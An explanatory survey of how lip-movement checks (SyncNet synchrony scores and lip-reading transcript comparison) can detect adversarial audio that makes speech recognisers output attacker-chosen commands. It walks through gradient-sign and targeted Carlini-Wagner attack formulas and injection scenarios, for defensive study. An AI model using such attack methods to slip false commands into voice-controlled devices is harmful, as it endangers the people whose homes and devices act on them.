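# Checking speech against lip movement to detect adversarial audio in speech recognition

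## Which attacks are lip checks meant to catch?

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into text. Many phones, cars and smart speakers act on this text immediately, so a person who can alter it can give the device orders. An attacker can alter the text by adding faint noise, computed to change the transcription, to someone's speech, or by getting a different voice into the recording. If the device also has a camera pointed at the person speaking, their mouth movements provide a second record of what they said. A lip check compares these movements with the sound or the transcribed text and raises an alarm when they don't match.

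Most research on comparing lip movements with sound concerns faked video. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) used the comparison to detect attacks on speech recognisers. They tested two recognisers, one that picks a single word from a list of 500 and one that transcribes six-word sentences. Each needed a different kind of attack, but both attacks exploit how a recogniser converts sound to text.

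### From sound to text

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage thousands of times a second. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that uses audio with 16,000 of these measurements (samples) a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. DeepSpeech divides the samples into 50 frames a second and calculates how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. A neural network, a large mathematical function with parameters fitted to examples, then gives each letter, the space and a "blank" symbol a probability for every frame.

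Frames and letters do not line up one to one, since a drawn-out vowel fills many frames. DeepSpeech handles this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. The frame sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many frame sequences collapse into the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of their probabilities, and the recogniser looks for the phrase with the highest total. Training uses the negative logarithm of the right phrase's probability as its *loss*, which is small when that probability is high, and an attacker can compute the same loss for a wrong phrase.

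An audio-visual recogniser uses video of the speaker's mouth as well as sound. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Papadopoulos and Harte, 2025) describes how AV-HuBERT, a widely used model, combines the two. One network turns each video frame of the mouth into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the matching stretch of sound. The model then joins the two lists and passes them to further layers that produce the text. The models that Ma and colleagues attacked combine video and sound in much the same way.

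An audio-visual recogniser may not resist forged sound on its own, even though it also uses the lips. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) tested six recent recognisers with the video removed, and their error rates on clean recordings hardly changed. Removing the sound instead multiplied the errors by ten to a hundred for most of the models. Even with noise ten times as powerful as the speech, the sound accounted for 38 to 46 per cent of the inputs' measured influence on the output. The study did not test attacks, but its results suggest that when sound and lips disagree in a quiet room, the output will usually match the sound, so a lip check has to be a separate test.

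### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example using Whisper Large, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and the sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Random noise changed one word, "roaming" to "blooming". A computed attack produced a line about the Olympics and a free world, followed by "have fun watching people?" three times.

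Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. No single input has moved much, but a second of sound has 16,000 of them. Real networks are not linear sums, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued (for images) that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* takes one step:

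x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the recording, y is the correct word and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising each audio sample slightly would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attacker shifts every sample by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, to move the prediction away from the correct word.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times with a smaller step size α:

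xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

After each step, "Clip" limits any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The iterated version recomputes the direction at each step, so it causes more errors within the same limit. Ma and colleagues used both versions on their word recogniser, with ε at 256, 512 or 1,024 for the sound samples. They also altered the video, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 255. The recogniser normally got 97.2 per cent of words right. The single-step attack cut this to between 10 and 38 per cent, depending on the limits, and the iterated attack cut it almost to zero.

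Neither method, in this form, lets the attacker choose the wrong word. For giving orders to a device that is a serious handicap, and Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient-sign step could garble a sentence but could not turn it into a chosen one. Their targeted attack searches for a perturbation δ instead:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · J(x + δ, t), with δ no louder than τ

Here t is the phrase the attacker wants. The first term keeps the added noise small, the second makes the recogniser favour t, and c sets the balance between them. The search makes up to 5,000 small adjustments. Whenever it succeeds, the attacker lowers the loudness limit τ and searches again, stopping when no solution is found. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and produced the exact phrase every time. The noise was on average 31 decibels below the speech, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth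 of the speech's peak. The method could also make music transcribe as a sentence, or make speech transcribe as nothing at all. Ma and colleagues used a simpler form against their sentence recogniser, minimising the loss for t while keeping δ under a fixed size in both sound and video.

The targeted attack still works on current designs. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran it against four types of recogniser, including Whisper, and in most settings the output matched the attacker's phrase with almost no errors. But many of the attacks on Whisper failed when the same model used a different number format for its arithmetic.

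An attacker needs to know the recogniser's parameters to compute a gradient, and needs a way to deliver the altered sound. The first requirement has loosened. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial speech computed on a small Whisper model also caused large errors in other Whisper sizes and in unrelated recognisers, though causing errors is easier than forcing a phrase. As for delivery, Carlini and Wagner fed their altered audio in as files, and it stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid the noise beneath louder parts of the speech well enough to pass a test with human listeners, and separately made progress on attacks that still work in simulated rooms. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box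 Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, judges that the earlier attacks that did work through the air were not truly imperceptible. The most credible attacker on a visible person's own speech is therefore someone who can tamper with the digital audio after the microphone captures it.

### What the mouth gives away

A *phoneme* is a unit of sound that separates one word from another, like the first sounds of "pat" and "bat". A *viseme* is its visible counterpart. In *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings*, Bear and Harvey (2018) give the working definition "a set of phonemes which have identical appearance on the lips" and point out that researchers have not agreed on a single list. Papadopoulos and Harte use a list that sorts 39 English phonemes into 13 visemes. P, b and m share a viseme because all three begin with closed lips. They differ in throat vibration and in airflow through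 the nose, which a camera can't record. K, g, n, l and three other consonants share another viseme because they are made mainly with the tongue and throat.

Even the coarse classes, visemes, are hard to recover from video. Papadopoulos and Harte trained a small classifier to identify visemes from the internal representations of AV-HuBERT. It was right 69 per cent of the time from video alone and 93 per cent with clean sound added. But p, b and m give a checker unusually firm evidence, because speakers almost always close their lips to make them, so an open mouth on a clear "b" is suspicious. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues examined 1,582 of these sounds in genuine video and found that the lips closed in 99.7 per cent of them. They attributed the few exceptions to labelling or transcription errors.

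A check can also ignore phonemes and compare only the timing of lip movement and sound. The same muscular actions shape the mouth and the sound, so the two rise and fall together. Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues (2009), in *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech*, measured the area of the mouth opening and the loudness of the voice in 20 people reading short sentences. The correlation averaged 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 across speakers. They also measured the gap between the lips in 15 other speakers, using passages of 16 to 25 seconds, and found a correlation of 0.28. It dropped to about zero when they paired the lip movements from one passage with the sound of another.

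Speech sounds and lip movements are correlated, but only loosely. Both vary mostly at 2 to 7 cycles a second, about the pace of syllables, so a two-second command contains only a handful of movements to compare. A checker also can't rely on a constant delay between the two. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the mouth starts moving 100 to 300 milliseconds before the voice, while *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech* argues that the sound can come anywhere from slightly before the lip movement to well after it.

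### Four attacks on one command

Suppose a woman in front of a camera says "play some music", and an attacker wants the device to act on "open the front door". This example separates four situations that are easy to confuse.

| Attack | Words the mouth forms | Words a listener hears | Text from the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed speech | play some music | play some music | open the front door |
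| Replaced track | play some music | open the front door | open the front door |
| Outside voice | none, or something unrelated | open the front door | open the front door |
| Joint forgery | open the front door | open the front door | open the front door |

*Perturbed speech* is the adversarial audio of the formulas above. The woman's lips close for the "p" of "play" and again where "some" runs into "music", and the sound has closures at the same points because it is still her voice with a little noise added. To a listener, the sound matches her lips. Only the transcript doesn't match, because it includes the "f" of "front", which is made with the lower lip against the teeth, and her mouth didn't make that movement.

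An attack that changes the transcript can make it disagree with the speaker's lip movements, and comparing the two checks for this directly. Comparing the sound with the lips can succeed only if the adversarial noise happens to disturb the measured match between them, as Ma and colleagues expected it to. Neither comparison has much chance of catching a perturbation that replaces a word with one that looks the same on the lips. If a speaker says "pay Pat" and the recogniser outputs "pay Matt", the transcript is wrong but fits her lip movements exactly.

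With a *replaced track*, the attacker leaves the video alone and swaps in other speech, perhaps a recording of the same person from another day. The new audio doesn't match the lips in rhythm or in words. An *outside voice* comes from a loudspeaker, a television or a second person while the person on camera is silent or talking about something else. People nearby can't recognise some of these commands as speech. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which voice assistants accepted garbled or inaudible commands played from a loudspeaker. A still mouth is strong evidence that the speech came from elsewhere, but this doesn't help with a replaced track, where the mouth is always moving. Both attacks inject speech, which gives any method that compares sound with lips a real mismatch to detect.

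In a *joint forgery*, the attacker supplies the video as well as the audio. Agarwal and colleagues describe retalking software, which takes a video of a person speaking and regenerates the mouth to match a new audio recording. When this works well, the mouth, sound and transcript all agree, so a checker can catch only the forger's mistakes. In one set of such videos, the lips closed for only 77 per cent of the p, b and m sounds.

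Evidence about one of these attacks does not apply to the others. A detector that catches 90% of swapped audio tracks may be useless against perturbed speech, because the original track has been altered rather than replaced.

### How to score a check

A lip check usually gives each clip a suspicion score and flags those above some threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of attacks flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine clips flagged. The invented counts below show how one detector might perform at three thresholds on 100 attacks and 100 genuine clips.

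| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 2 | 60% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Low | 97 | 30 | 97% | 30% | 0.85 |

At the middle threshold, the detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and flags 10 per cent of genuine clips, so its *equal error rate* is 10 per cent.

*F1* combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. It is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. It depends heavily on the ratio of attacks to genuine clips. With 10 attacks and 1,000 genuine clips, the middle threshold would catch 9 attacks and raise 100 false alarms, and F1 would drop from 0.90 to 0.15. Ma and colleagues compute F1 once for attacks and once for genuine clips and report the average. Averaging this way would raise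 the top row from 0.74 to 0.78.

*AUC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. All three rows describe the same detector, so they share one AUC, about 0.94 if ties count as half.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks fake clips above genuine ones, so it can stay high while a deployed detector misclassifies many clips. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), which concerns forged video and not attacks on recognisers, reports that with one kind of light noise on the audio, a detector's AUC was 98 per cent but its F1 was only 64 per cent. The detector still ranked nearly every fake above nearly every genuine clip, but the noise had shifted the scores, so the threshold no longer separated the two groups well.

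## How does a synchrony score flag adversarial noise?

Ma and colleagues used SyncNet, an existing network, instead of training a new detector. SyncNet scores how well a stretch of sound fits a stretch of mouth movement. Chung and Zisserman presented it in *Out of time* as a tool for television, where the sound can lag or lead the picture by several hundred milliseconds. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial noise to worsen the fit, even though the person on screen did speak, so they treated a low score as a sign of attack.

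It isn't obvious that a synchrony score should flag adversarial noise, because SyncNet is designed to detect speech that is out of time with the lips, and adversarial noise doesn't change the timing of the speech.

### Two encoders and a distance

SyncNet consists of two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a list of numbers. The video encoder takes five consecutive greyscale images of the mouth, which at 25 frames a second cover a fifth of a second. The audio encoder takes the matching fifth of a second of sound in the form of a small grid, with 20 time steps and 13 numbers for each. These numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), summarise which frequencies carry the energy at that moment. Each encoder puts out 256 numbers, and the straight-line distance between the two lists measures how badly sound and mouth agree:

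d = ‖v − a‖₂

Here v comes from the video and a from the sound. The distance means nothing until training gives it a meaning. Chung and Zisserman trained the two encoders together on pairs of video and sound, some genuine (y = 1) and some false (y = 0), so as to minimise

E = (1/2N) · Σ [ y · d² + (1 − y) · max(margin − d, 0)² ]

over N pairs. A genuine pair adds its squared distance to the total, so training pulls its two lists together. A false pair adds something only while its distance is below the margin. Training pushes such pairs apart until they reach the margin and then leaves them alone.

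The training pairs needed no labelling by hand. Chung and Zisserman took the genuine pairs from 606 hours of BBC broadcasts, assuming that television is usually in sync, and made the false ones by shifting the sound of the same clip by up to two seconds. The voice, face and room stay the same, so the network can only use timing to tell the pairs apart. Because some broadcasts had dubbed voices or sync errors, Chung and Zisserman trained the network once, discarded the supposedly genuine pairs whose sound and video it placed too far apart, and trained it again.

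### From distances to a confidence score

To find out how far a clip is out of sync, Chung and Zisserman take one five-frame window of video and measure its distance to every window of sound within one second on either side. They do the same for other video windows in the clip and average the results for each time shift. Writing k for the shift in frames:

D(k) = average over i of ‖vᵢ − aᵢ₊ₖ‖₂, for k from −25 to +25

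offset = the k at which D(k) is smallest

confidence = median of D(k) − minimum of D(k)

Nearly all of the 51 shifts are wrong, so the median is the typical distance between these lip movements and speech that doesn't belong to them. The confidence is this median minus the distance at the best shift. It is about 6 to 7 in the well-matched examples that Chung and Zisserman plot. When sound and mouth are unrelated, no shift is much better than the others, so the confidence is close to zero.

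The distances below are invented, and the table lists seven shifts instead of 51.

| Shift of the sound (seconds) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | 13.1 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Same clip with adversarial noise | 13.0 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.8 |

For the genuine clip, the median is 12.8 and the minimum is 6.4, so the confidence is 6.4. The noise hardly changes the distances at the wrong shifts, which were already large, but it raises the distance at the right one. The attacked clip has a median of 12.7, a minimum of 9.1 and a confidence of 3.6. With a threshold of 5, the detector would flag the attacked clip and pass the genuine one. Both clips have an offset of zero, so the offset can't be used to detect the attack. If the noise had raised the distance at the right shift only to 7.3, the confidence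 would have been 5.4 and the detector would have passed the attacked clip.

A constant delay between sound and video moves the low point to a different offset without making it shallower. In *KeyFace*, Bigata, Stypułkowski and colleagues (2025) shifted genuine video against its sound and found that SyncNet's confidence stayed flat for shifts up to about 400 milliseconds. They count this as a fault because they wanted to grade the lip sync of generated video, where a lag of 100 milliseconds should lower the score. It is useful to a defender because the delay from a slow camera or wireless microphone won't set off the alarm.

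Clip length matters much more. A window of a fifth of a second may fall in a pause or in the middle of a long vowel, where there is little movement to match. Chung and Zisserman found that a single window gave an offset acceptable to a human viewer 81 per cent of the time, and that averaging over a clip raised this to more than 99 per cent. They also used the confidence to identify who was speaking in scenes with several people. Averaging over 10 frames gave F1 scores between 83 and 98 per cent, depending on the person, and averaging over 100 frames gave at least 99.8 per cent for everyone.

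One of the two datasets that Ma and colleagues used has clips of only 29 frames. Each clip contains 25 five-frame windows, and shifting the sound by a full second leaves none of them with an audio window to compare against. Software has to either search a smaller range of shifts or pad the missing sound, and either way the median is based on less evidence than in a longer recording.

### Where the noise shows up

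The method works only if noise computed to mislead a speech recogniser also changes the output of SyncNet's encoders. One reason to expect this is that the MFCCs depend on the logarithm of the sound's energy, so a faint noise that makes no difference to them during a vowel can change them greatly in the gap between two words.

In their mildest attacks, Ma and colleagues let each audio sample change by up to 256 on a scale that runs to 32,767. A single-step attack moves every sample by exactly the limit, so the noise has an average level of 256. Suppose that a vowel has a level of 3,000 and a quiet gap a level of 50 (both figures are invented). If noise and speech are unrelated, their energies add. The vowel then gains a negligible 0.03 decibels, while the gap gains about 14, enough to turn near-silence into audible hiss. This rough calculation ignores how the energy divides between frequencies,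 but it suggests that the attack is easier to detect in quiet moments, because SyncNet learned to match a closed or resting mouth with quiet and the noise replaces that quiet with hiss.

Changing the video can have a similar effect by moving v instead of a. Ma and colleagues' attacks changed both the audio and the video.

### The attacks and the datasets

LRW ("Lip Reading in the Wild") consists of clips from BBC television. Each clip lasts 29 frames, or 1.16 seconds, and contains one of 500 words, which the recogniser has to identify. The clips resemble SyncNet's training material, which probably helps the detector on LRW. GRID consists of studio recordings of people reading six-word commands in a fixed order: a verb, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb.

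The attacks were *white-box*, meaning the attacker has the recogniser's full design and parameters. The three limits on changes to the sound were between 0.8 and 3.1 per cent of full scale. On LRW, Ma and colleagues combined each of these with three limits on changes to the pixels, between 1.6 and 6.3 per cent of the brightness range, and used both the single-step and the iterated gradient-sign methods.

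On GRID, the attacker chooses the sentence that the recogniser should output. The sample clips page for the paper *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* gives "bin blue at a zero please" and "lay red at c eight soon" as targets. A *partly targeted* attack succeeds if the transcript's word error rate against the target is at most 50 per cent, which allows three mistakes in six words. A *fully targeted* attack must get every word right. Both attacks aim for the type of sentence the recogniser was built to output, which is easier than aiming for an arbitrary phrase. GRID has only four verbs, four colours, four prepositions and four adverbs, so even a random GRID sentence shares about one word with the target.

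Ma and colleagues then computed SyncNet's confidence for attacked and genuine clips. They chose the alarm threshold using F1 on validation clips, which were kept apart from the test set, and also reported AUC. The ranges below cover the different noise limits.

| Attack | Effect on the recogniser | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| LRW, single-step | accuracy falls from 97.2% to between 10% and 38% | 0.83 to 0.99 |
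| LRW, iterated | accuracy falls from 97.2% to between 0% and 0.07% | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| GRID, partly targeted | at least half of the target sentence; over 90% success at three of six settings | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GRID, fully targeted | the whole target sentence | 0.83 to 0.90 |

(The paper's prose puts accuracy under the iterated attack at up to 7 per cent. Its table of results has 0.07.)

SyncNet's score helps distinguish adversarial from clean audio, but how well varies widely. With an AUC of 0.99, the detector misranks one in a hundred pairs of clean and adversarial samples, compared with nearly one in four at 0.77.

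Detection scores are best for the single-step attack, which attackers have the least reason to use. Anyone who can run it can also run the iterated version, which does more damage and is harder to detect. The GRID results matter most for anyone worried about false commands to a device, because the attacker chooses the words only in those tests. The AUCs there range from 0.74 to 0.90.

### Why better attacks are harder to detect

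The attack that does more damage to the recogniser affects the synchrony score less because the two networks respond to different properties of the noise. The recogniser's errors depend mostly on the noise's direction, since the attacker has worked out whether raising or lowering each audio sample will harm recognition. SyncNet was not the target, so the noise affects it much like ordinary interference, and the effect depends mostly on how much noise there is.

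A single-step attack calculates the direction in which to shift each audio sample only once, from the clean recording. These directions become less accurate as the sound moves further from that recording, so some of the noise no longer helps against the recogniser but still disturbs SyncNet. The iterated attack recalculates the directions at each step and can shift a sample by any amount within the limit. It causes more recognition errors with less distortion, so it disturbs SyncNet less.

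An experiment on a related network supports the idea that noise designed to fool one network mostly fails to fool another. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on TalkNet, which uses sound and face video to decide whether the person on screen is speaking. Noise computed on TalkNet itself badly degraded its performance, but noise computed on two slightly altered versions had almost no effect on the original. If noise carries over so poorly between near-copies, a perturbation made for a speech recogniser should affect SyncNet little more than ordinary noise would. However, adversarial speech made for one Whisper model does cause errors in unrelated recognisers, so the evidence is mixed.

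On GRID, the fully targeted attacks are easier to detect than the partly targeted ones, even though they are stronger. Forcing six chosen words probably takes more distortion than forcing three, and the score picks up that distortion.

By the same reasoning, a synchrony score could face harder attacks than those in the experiment. Ma and colleagues kept the noise under a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner's method keeps lowering the limit as long as the attack succeeds, and Qin and colleagues hid their noise beneath the louder parts of the speech. If SyncNet picks up the noise mainly in quiet gaps, hiding it under loud speech removes much of the evidence, even when the attacker doesn't know about SyncNet.

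### What the scores mean for a working alarm

Anyone building this check into a device must first decide how many genuine commands it may reject. Ma and colleagues did not report how many attacks the detector catches at a fixed false alarm rate, and AUC alone doesn't determine that number. If the scores of genuine and attacked clips both follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not, the AUCs translate roughly as follows.

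| AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.83 | 38% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a voice assistant would reject one genuine command in twenty, which most people would find irritating. The detector would still miss roughly two in five attacks at the best AUC for chosen words, and more than three in four at the worst. The score is therefore a weak basis for accepting or rejecting commands on its own, but it could be useful as one signal among several, or as a reason to ask "did you mean to open the door?" before doing anything irreversible.

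The threshold from the experiment would not suit a real device either, because Ma and colleagues chose it by F1 score, which depends on the share of commands that are adversarial, and almost every command in a real home is genuine.

Harmless processing can also shift the score. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, changed only the audio encoding of a large set of talking-head videos. SyncNet's confidence and minimum distance moved by 0.4 on average, and by as much as 1.2 for some clips, although people could not notice any difference. Switching between two common video formats had similar effects. In the invented example above, the genuine clip cleared the threshold by 1.4, so a change of format could remove nearly all of that margin. A defender would need to set the threshold using recordings from the same microphone,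 camera and software as the device. Otherwise the false alarm rate may be far higher than expected. When Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, rebuilt SyncNet as a baseline for detecting forged video, it classified only 25.6 per cent of genuine videos correctly.

### Noise in the sound alone

All of Ma and colleagues' attacks altered both the video and the sound. That suits a test of audio-visual recognisers, but many devices transcribe from sound alone and would use the camera only for the synchrony check. An attacker doesn't need to alter the video to change such a device's transcript, and may have no access to it. Ma and colleagues did not test attacks on the sound alone, so their AUCs don't measure how well a synchrony score detects them.

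A synchrony score may detect an attack less well when only the sound is altered. The video encoder's output is then unchanged, so any change in the score has to come from the sound. Chen and colleagues compared noise in the sound with noise in the video on TalkNet, using 450 clips that it had classified correctly. At one setting, noise in the sound alone lowered TalkNet's average precision from 100 to 99 per cent. Noise in the video alone lowered it to 77 per cent, and noise in both lowered it to 65 per cent. If SyncNet behaves similarly, much of the signal that Ma and colleagues detected may have come from noise in the video. However, TalkNet does a different task, and Chen and colleagues set separate limits for sound and video, so noise in the sound may have had little effect partly because its limit was tighter.

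However, an attacker who leaves the video alone gets no help from it in misleading an audio-visual recogniser, and might have to make the audio noise louder, which would make it easier to detect. This would matter more if recognisers relied heavily on the lips, but Cappellazzo and colleagues found that they take most of their information from the sound in clean recordings. The argument doesn't apply to a recogniser that uses no video.

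Attacks on sound alone can be effective against models that also take in video. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports such attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, with success rates of up to 96 per cent on a set of questions about video clips. In those attacks, the models' average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. A defender who relied on a drop in confidence would miss most of them, which is a good reason to have an outside check. Whether a synchrony score can detect sound-only noise is an open question. Testing it would require only the same datasets and code, with the pixel limit set to zero.

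Ma and colleagues also assumed that the attacker ignores the detector. But SyncNet is a neural network, so an attacker could use its gradients to search for noise that also evades detection. Their experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work against such an attack.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026, or to have tested a newer synchrony network against adversarial speech. The closest recent work, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025), develops attacks that exploit the links between successive frames and between sound and picture, along with a training method that makes models more resistant to attack. Its experiments use Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of videos of everyday actions with characteristic noises, so they involve neither transcripts nor lip sync. The evidence that a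 synchrony score can detect attacks on speech recognition still comes from one research group, two datasets and one detector.

Two members of that group, Petridis and Pantic, have since criticized the detector itself. *KeyFace*, which they wrote with Bigata and others, reports that SyncNet has "significant reliability issues even on ground truth data", meaning on genuine recordings. They replaced it with LipScore, a measure that uses a lip-reading network trained on six times as much data. In their tests, LipScore fell steadily as they shifted the video by larger amounts, while SyncNet's confidence stayed flat.

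However, LipScore can't directly replace SyncNet in a detector, because it compares a generated video with a genuine video of the same speech and never uses the sound. A defender has one video and one soundtrack, and needs to know whether they match. The lip reader inside LipScore might still be useful, because it was trained to recognise words from mouth movements, and adversarial audio causes errors in the words the speech recogniser outputs.

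## Can lip reading verify the words in a transcript?

A transcript check compares words instead of timing. One model transcribes the sound, a second transcribes the mouth movements from silent video, and the device raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much.

All the published tests of this idea seem to use deepfakes, videos in which a forger has altered the face, the voice or both. A listener hears the false words in a deepfake but not in adversarial audio, so a method that scores well on deepfakes may not detect attacks on speech recognisers.

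### Counting the edits

The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *DiMoDif*, divide it by the combined length of the texts:

d = edits / (length of text A + length of text B)

The result ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no characters in common. The scale reaches 1 only if each edit inserts or deletes a single character, so replacing a letter counts as two edits.

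Suppose again that a woman says "play some music" and an attack makes the recogniser output "open the front door". The lip reader makes a typical mistake and outputs "may some music", because m and p look alike on the lips and the l barely shows.

| Clip | Text from the sound | Text from the lips | Edits | Combined length | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | play some music | may some music | 3 | 29 | 0.10 |
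| Attacked | open the front door | may some music | 27 | 33 | 0.82 |

Spaces count as characters. In the genuine clip, the edits delete p and l and insert m. In the attacked clip, only three characters match in order, and the edits must delete all the others. A threshold of 0.5 would easily separate the two clips despite the lip reader's mistake.

*Zero-Shot Fake Video Detection by Audio-Visual Consistency* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word error rate instead. This is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference text. The paper uses the speech recognition transcript as the reference because speech recognition is more accurate than lip reading. The genuine clip above would have an error rate of 33 per cent and the attacked clip 100 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the lip reader outputs more words than the reference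 contains. For short commands, counting characters is safer, because misreading "play" as "may" then counts as a small error instead of a third of the sentence.

### Keeping the two readings separate

The lip reader must work from the video alone. An audio-visual recogniser would transcribe more accurately, but it fills gaps in one stream with information from the other. Koutlis and Papadopoulos avoid such models because filling these gaps makes the two streams of a forged video look as consistent as those of a genuine one.

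Joint models also rely mainly on the sound, as Cappellazzo and colleagues found. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested three recognisers on recordings from cameras in front of and beside the speaker. Using the lips alone, the best model had an error rate of 65 per cent with the front view and 93 per cent with the side view. When it also had the sound, its error rate hardly changed, from 11.6 to 11.9 per cent. A defender who gave this model both sound and video to check a transcript against the lips would mostly be comparing the sound with itself.

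The defender can use a model that handles both sound and lip movement instead of a dedicated lip-reading model, as long as they run each stream through it separately. Li and colleagues, for example, used AV-HuBERT to extract separate features for sound and lips.

### Results on forged video

Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, brought the full-transcript test to video forensics. They transcribed the audio and the lip movements independently and found that the two transcripts differed significantly more in lip-sync deepfakes than in authentic videos. They tested the method on deepfakes of varying length and resolution, some they had made and some already in circulation. Li and colleagues published the same idea in the same month.

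Koutlis and Papadopoulos then tested a simple threshold for d on three large collections of deepfakes. They also built DiMoDif, a more elaborate detector that compares speech features frame by frame.

| Collection | Extent of the forgery | AUC, simple threshold | AUC, DiMoDif |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | whole clip | 0.933 | 0.997 |
| LAV-DF | selected words | 0.778 | 0.998 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | stretches about half as long as in LAV-DF | 0.628 | 0.963 |

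(The 0.628 comes from the validation clips of AV-Deepfake1M and the 0.963 from its test clips.)

The simple threshold does worse as the altered part gets shorter. *Do You Really Mean That?* (2022), which introduced LAV-DF, replaced chosen words in a transcript and regenerated the sound, the picture or both for those words only. If one five-letter word is replaced in a 100-character sentence, the replacement adds at most 10 edits to a combined length of 200, or 0.05. A lip reader that gets one word in five wrong can add up to 0.20 to any clip, forged or genuine, so its errors can hide the forgery.

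Even the high score of 0.933 on FakeAVCeleb reflects how legible the forged mouths are more than how well the test catches a change of words. In most of the dataset's fakes, software either regenerated the mouth to fit the sound or swapped the face and kept the speech, so the lips and sound are supposed to carry the same words. The transcripts differ largely because lip readers struggle with synthetic mouths. Koutlis and Papadopoulos observe that mouths in face swaps sometimes move unnaturally, which makes them harder to lip-read while the sound remains easy to transcribe. Adversarial audio with untouched video presents the opposite case, in which a real mouth is paired with the wrong words.

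### Comparing frame by frame

DiMoDif avoids the problem of short forgeries by never producing text. It uses the features, or lists of numbers, that a speech recogniser and a lip reader compute for each video frame and would normally turn into a transcript. For each frame, another network compares a window of about 15 frames of sound with 15 frames of lips (0.6 seconds at 25 frames a second), then combines the evidence from all frames into a verdict on the clip. A single altered word can then stand out because the rest of the sentence no longer dilutes it. In one LAV-DF clip, the similarity between the two sets of features stays close to 1 in the genuine parts and drops sharply during the forged one.

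This raises the AUC on AV-Deepfake1M from 0.628 to 0.963, but DiMoDif has to learn from labelled forgeries, whereas the simple threshold needs no forged examples. DiMoDif scored only 0.540 on AV-Deepfake1M after training on FakeAVCeleb alone, and 0.704 after training on LAV-DF.

*AuViRe* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2025), a successor by the same researchers, trains a network to reconstruct the speech features of one stream from the other and treats large reconstruction errors as a sign of forgery. It locates altered stretches more accurately than earlier methods on both LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M.

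### Real video with a false voice

On FakeAVCeleb clips with genuine video and a cloned voice, DiMoDif's AUC was 0.516, which is close to guessing. That looks especially bad for detecting injected speech, which also combines a real face with sound from elsewhere. The simple threshold did better, at 0.656, and Li and colleagues' version of it reached 0.688.

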